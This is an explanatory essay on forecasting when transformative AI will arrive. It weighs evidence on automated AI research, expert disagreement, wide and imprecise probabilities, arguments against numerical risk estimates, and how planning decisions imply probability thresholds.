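The same measurement can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AIs that improve AI keep accelerating progress until they reach superintelligence.

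Davidson's reason is that an explosion requires a feedback loop with three links. More capable AIs have to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase the total research effort, and that effort has to produce more capable AIs. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did. For the second, a doubling of progress rules out the view that a compute shortage would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour, but not the view that a shortage would begin to matter later, which he had always found more plausible. The third link looks only slightly stronger, so he concludes that progress could still either lead to an explosion or fall short of one.

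Tadepalli makes a similar point about what comes after automated research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AIs will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. People with longer timelines often expect the step from automated research to all white-collar work to be slow, because AIs would need data from fields outside AI research. People who hold that view would expect the acceleration at Anthropic as much as people who don't, so the likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1.

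### The same year seen from other places

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion from its own figures. It found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

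Seven weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements are compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same speed. AI would then be a major cause of the gains without making the index rise faster. His remark might also reflect newer models, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence of acceleration than a measured index.

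Tadepalli thinks DeepMind's results are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. He also asks how DeepMind could have caught up with its rivals if the quality of a company's internal AIs now decided who led. His argument counts against the claim that AI's help already determines progress at every leading company, but less against METR's claim about Anthropic.

Horizons on real work were also much shorter than the benchmark trend implied. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's 80% time horizon with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If both horizons grew equally fast, the real one would reach any given length 20 months after the extrapolated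 one. But between June and October, OpenAI's horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the delay was increasing.

A consistent forecaster has to count these results along with METR's. Suppose, again using invented ratios, that the Anthropic study favours superexponential growth by a ratio of 4, while the steadier evidence from Google and OpenAI favours the alternatives by a ratio of 2. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 2 in favour of superexponential growth, and the forecasters in the worked example end at 18% and 75%. If they counted only the alarming Anthropic study, they would end at 31% and 86%. Tadepalli calls people's reactions that autumn "suspiciously asymmetric".

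The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast mainly because of AI's sudden advance in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this on the expectation that other fields will see similar advances. That inference is stronger for AI research, where experiments can often show whether an idea works, than for fields where it takes years to tell a good decision from a bad one.

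The researcher Ege Erdil was much less persuaded. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation was 2040. So he doesn't take the recent acceleration as a sign that full automation is likely within a few years.

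Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their dates suggest. The middle of the project's range for AIs that can do all white-collar work is 50% before 2028, or odds of 1 to 1, and Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Leaving aside the different deadlines and definitions, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. A modest difference in priors, or in the weight they give the METR study, is enough to explain that gap.

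### When opponents share their evidence

In April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could bring two camps closer to agreement about the risk from AI, rather than about when AI will arrive. The study followed the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which, according to the institute, domain experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about key risks to humanity.

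The study brought together 22 participants in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. They exchanged arguments and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

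Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants' own estimates implied that resolving one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

This is partly because the two groups started from very different odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830, so their odds differed by a factor of roughly 200. If both groups accepted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe, the concerned group would rise to 71% and the sceptics to 1.2%, and the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 70. The sceptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's original 20%, and few questions that resolve within seven years could provide it.

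The groups agreed much more closely on a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So part of their dispute about this century was probably about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such damage, which is what timeline forecasts try to estimate.

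## Wide, imprecise or no probabilities

The sceptics and the concerned group shared their evidence but mostly kept their own views. When nobody can settle which prior is right, a forecaster might spread one distribution over many decades, report a range of probabilities instead of a single one, or give no number at all.

### A wide distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

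Ord gives two reasons for having a wide distribution. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that the others see things more clearly. Second, many of those people have wide distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it by then, and his 80% interval ended after 2050. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was much more definite in early 2025, when he expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses almost certainly by 2030. Ord's argument from disagreement mainly counts against narrow forecasts like Amodei's.

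A single expert's opinion can be evidence about when AGI will arrive. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says that we can't simply dismiss predictions of imminent superintelligence, partly because people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. That is a good reason if those people would be less likely to take the predictions seriously were they false. But experts would probably disagree about as much in 2026 whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or in 2050, so their disagreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those dates.

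Disagreement among forecasters is evidence of how wrong they can be. Suppose two experts with separate evidence estimate the date at 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. If both are right about their own accuracy, the best combined estimate is 2040 with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, narrower than either of theirs. But two such experts would differ by 20 years or more only about once in 200 cases. More likely, at least one of them has underestimated their possible error. Someone who can't tell which one, and gives each distribution equal weight, gets a standard deviation of 11 years.

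This supports Ord when the experts are equally skilled and we can't explain why they differ, which seems to be common. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. When two experts differ only because they define AGI differently, a forecaster can correct for that instead of widening the forecast.

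A wide distribution is still a prior, and saying only that the date is very uncertain doesn't determine which one to use, because many different distributions are equally wide. If a forecaster spreads the 80% probability in Ord's interval evenly over the years, the chance of arrival is 12% within five years and 17% within 12. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time gives 22% and 42%. Ord's own figures are about 20% and 50%.

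### Planning for early or late arrival

Ord cares about width mainly because it affects plans. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. Since he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first, a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He therefore suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field. He also warns officials not to pick whichever plausible date suits them. Similarly, a mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't.

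The researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave AI roughly a 25% chance of fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He argued that work aimed at short timelines achieves more because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less by the time the work matters, and the danger is greater. He also expected this work to be fairly useful if AI came late, more so than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI came early.

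Ord's and Greenblatt's probabilities can also favor different projects. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. At Ord's 20% probability of early arrival, the first project is better only if its benefit, when it helps, is more than four times the second's. At Greenblatt's 50%, which concerns a different milestone, its benefit only has to be larger than the second's. If the first project would also do half as much good as the second when AI arrives later, the multiple required at Ord's probability falls from four to two.

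One reader doubted that acting on short timelines does so little harm when they turn out to be wrong. The reader pointed out that AI companies use the belief that powerful AI is coming soon to justify advancing the technology themselves.

### A set of distributions

Some philosophers would object that even Ord's distribution is more precise than the evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Perhaps it should be 0.75, but it is hard to see what would make 0.75 right and 0.75001 wrong. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts that the economist John Maynard Keynes denied in 1921 that practical judgement could put a number on every probability.

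An *imprecise probability* replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule to each one and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give to an event. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the view that the set should include every distribution that is in some sense compatible with the evidence.

One of the academics who reviewed Davidson's report on AGI wanted something like imprecise probabilities. With ordinary probabilities, a coin that we know is fair and a coin that we know nothing about both get a 50% chance of heads. With imprecise probabilities, the fair coin still gets exactly 50%, but the unknown one might get the whole range from 0 to 100%. However, an ordinary Bayesian can also tell the coins apart by how their probabilities change with evidence. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule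 gives the unknown coin a 92% chance of another head, while the fair coin stays at 50%.

Bradley argues that some imprecise probabilities meet several criteria better than precise ones do. One criterion is that irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem should not affect the answer. Laplace's rule has trouble meeting it, since its forecast for AGI changed when a trial lasted a month instead of a year. A forecaster who uses a set of distributions can include those from both trial lengths.

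For the chance of AGI by 2036, such a range might be Davidson's 1–18%. Davidson used weights to reach a single figure of 8%, but a forecaster using imprecise probabilities would report only the range.

But the ends of that range are no easier to defend than its middle. Slightly more pessimistic inputs would have put the bottom of the range at 0.5%. Davidson also explains in the report for Open Philanthropy that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable answer to constrain the inputs, so the range depends partly on that judgment.

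### Priors too vague to learn from evidence

New evidence changes a range of probabilities but doesn't always narrow it. Suppose the probability of AGI by 2036 is put at 1–18%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't raises the range to 9–69%. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 would instead raise it to 91–99.5%.

If a forecaster starts with a set containing every probability strictly between 0 and 1, evidence never narrows the range. However strong the evidence, some probability in the set starts low enough to end at 1% and another starts high enough to end at 99%. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Roger White and Aron Vallinder argue that it undermines the main reason for using a set, which was to let beliefs reflect only the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains that the apparent solutions also conflict with that aim.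 For example, a forecaster can learn from evidence again by dropping the most extreme probabilities, but the evidence hasn't ruled those out.

Davidson's framework shows how much such a choice matters. Suppose we count 71 calendar years of failure by the end of 2026 and allow any first-trial probability between 0 and 1. If the number of virtual successes has no upper limit, some priors in the set barely change in response to those failures, and the probability of AGI by 2036 still ranges from 0 to 100%. If every prior has exactly one virtual success, those failures narrow the range to 0 to 12%.

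Evidence can turn a precise probability into a vague one, an effect called *dilation*. In Nielsen and Stewart's coin example, two people agreed on 50% until they saw the coin land, and then disagreed sharply. A single forecaster whose set of probabilities includes both views would go from 50% to a range of 10–90%. Critics often object to imprecise probabilities because of dilation, but Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar effects occur in a much broader class of theories.

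### The case against using any number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather that policymakers ignored some probabilities altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, are concerned with the chance that AI will cause human extinction, not with dates. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that imposes costly restrictions because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to people who doubt it.
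2. A forecaster can justify one inductively, from a record of similar cases; deductively, from a reliable model; or subjectively, by personal judgement.
3. Nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to provide a record.
4. Nobody has a reliable model of how technology and its governance will develop.
5. Without a record or a model, personal judgement is a guess, and track records can't show whose guesses are best.
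6. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

They support the fifth step by citing the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A quarter of its AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower than that. Scoring the forecasts doesn't help, because it barely penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and another differed only in never going below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

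Narayanan and Kapoor are more positive about forecasts of AI milestones, and their argument does apply less well to dates, because the problem with tiny probabilities mostly disappears. If events have a true probability of 20% and a forecaster always says 40%, roughly 50 resolved questions are enough to expose the error. But only one of those questions can be about the first arrival of transformative AI, so the forecaster's record on the other 49 helps us judge that forecast only if the same skill applies to it.

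The inductive step applies to some parts of a timeline. Other technologies provide a decent record for forecasting the price of computation, but there is no precedent for how much effective compute AGI will need. The deductive step applies almost unchanged, because Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a weak model is the attempt to infer AGI's computing requirements from the human brain, which was the basis of Bio Anchors. Personal judgements about dates also vary widely, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed.

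Another problem with dates is that people disagree about what counts as arrival. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of human–machine intelligence parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast but thought it was of little use for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Ord keeps his milestone vague for a similar reason. A precise one would be easier to check, but he would then have to forecast how it relates to the changes he cares about.

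Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful to policymakers. Hickman argues that one benefit is accountability, since others can check who has predicted AI progress well. This reply is more convincing for AI milestones than for extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and said that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on the original essay, Englander wondered how they could be so confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

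### What Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted since

The two have since set out their expectations mostly in words. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents their view that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society without becoming a separate, superintelligent species. That November they wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and his co-authors agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal tool until strong AGI appears. They expected current benchmarks to saturate by 2028 and AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, but they gave no probabilities for these forecasts.

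By July 2026, Narayanan had added a condition to the framework. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called it correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, causes a sudden break. In a later note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan predicted that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs wouldn't cause such a break, because people would still do the essential work that nobody can specify as a task.

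A government that relied on this prediction would treat an abrupt change as unlikely, even if no one wrote down a percentage. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than measures that make society more resilient. How much stronger depends partly on how likely the harms are and how soon they could come.

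### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues propose that officials use forecasts to build scenarios instead of looking for the most likely year. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely or disagree on the odds. AI planners could similarly choose futures that are plausible, important and poorly prepared for, and work out a response to each.

Some measures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if it arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. RAND's researchers want officials to state their timeline assumptions openly and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Two of the triggers they suggest are AI completing multi-week software projects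 on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

Planners who work this way don't have to agree whether a probability is 8% or 12%, but they still need priors to decide which futures are plausible enough to plan for and how to divide the budget among them. The triggers are also thresholds, and it can be hard to tell when one has been crossed. Redwood Research estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a 50% time horizon of about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily checked software tasks, so the first trigger had arguably been met by early 2026. On ordinary work at AI companies, it estimates that the same model's horizon would have been only four to six hours. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses because people dispute what a milestone means even as AI passes it.

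They also describe a common argument for assuming an early date, which is that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too soon. They counter that premature rules do harm that is harder to see. Such rules can favour large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

### The probability implied by a plan

The main reply to anyone who refuses to give a number is that their plans still depend on one. Suppose preparations cost C and would prevent a loss of L if transformative AI arrived by 2036, but would otherwise be wasted. If p is the probability of arrival by then, the preparations are worth their cost when

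p × L > C, or p > C/L

If they cost $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, C/L is 5%. A government is then acting as if p is above 5% if it pays, and below 5% if it declines.

This implies only a limit on the probability. It also assumes that the government weighs expected costs and benefits. A government that thinks p is 10% might still decline because it has no money, or because it can't justify the expense to voters, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's original concern. So the reply shows that any plan depends on assumptions about dates, but not that anyone's published probability deserves trust.

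A range is often enough to make the decision. The table applies the rule to the bottom, middle and top of Davidson's range.

| Cost as a share of the loss prevented | If p is 1% | If p is 8% | If p is 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 5% | Don't | Prepare | Prepare |
| 30% | Don't | Don't | Don't |

People whose probabilities differ within the range of 1% to 18% can still agree on the first and last rows. They have to argue about the prior only in the middle row, unless they adopt some other rule, such as preparing for the worst case in the range. That rule has the same practical effect as choosing 18%.

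Greater uncertainty should also raise the probability that people who expect AGI to come late give to early arrival, so it is a poor reason for them to ignore the next few years. Suppose a sceptic's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then about 2%. If the sceptic decides that nobody can know the date that accurately and doubles the standard deviation, the chance rises to 16%.

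For someone who expects AGI very soon, the effect is the opposite. If their best guess is 2028, raising the standard deviation from one year to four lowers their probability of AGI by 2030 from 98% to 69%. They then have a 31% chance of needing plans for the 2030s or later, and more reason to begin projects that take a decade.
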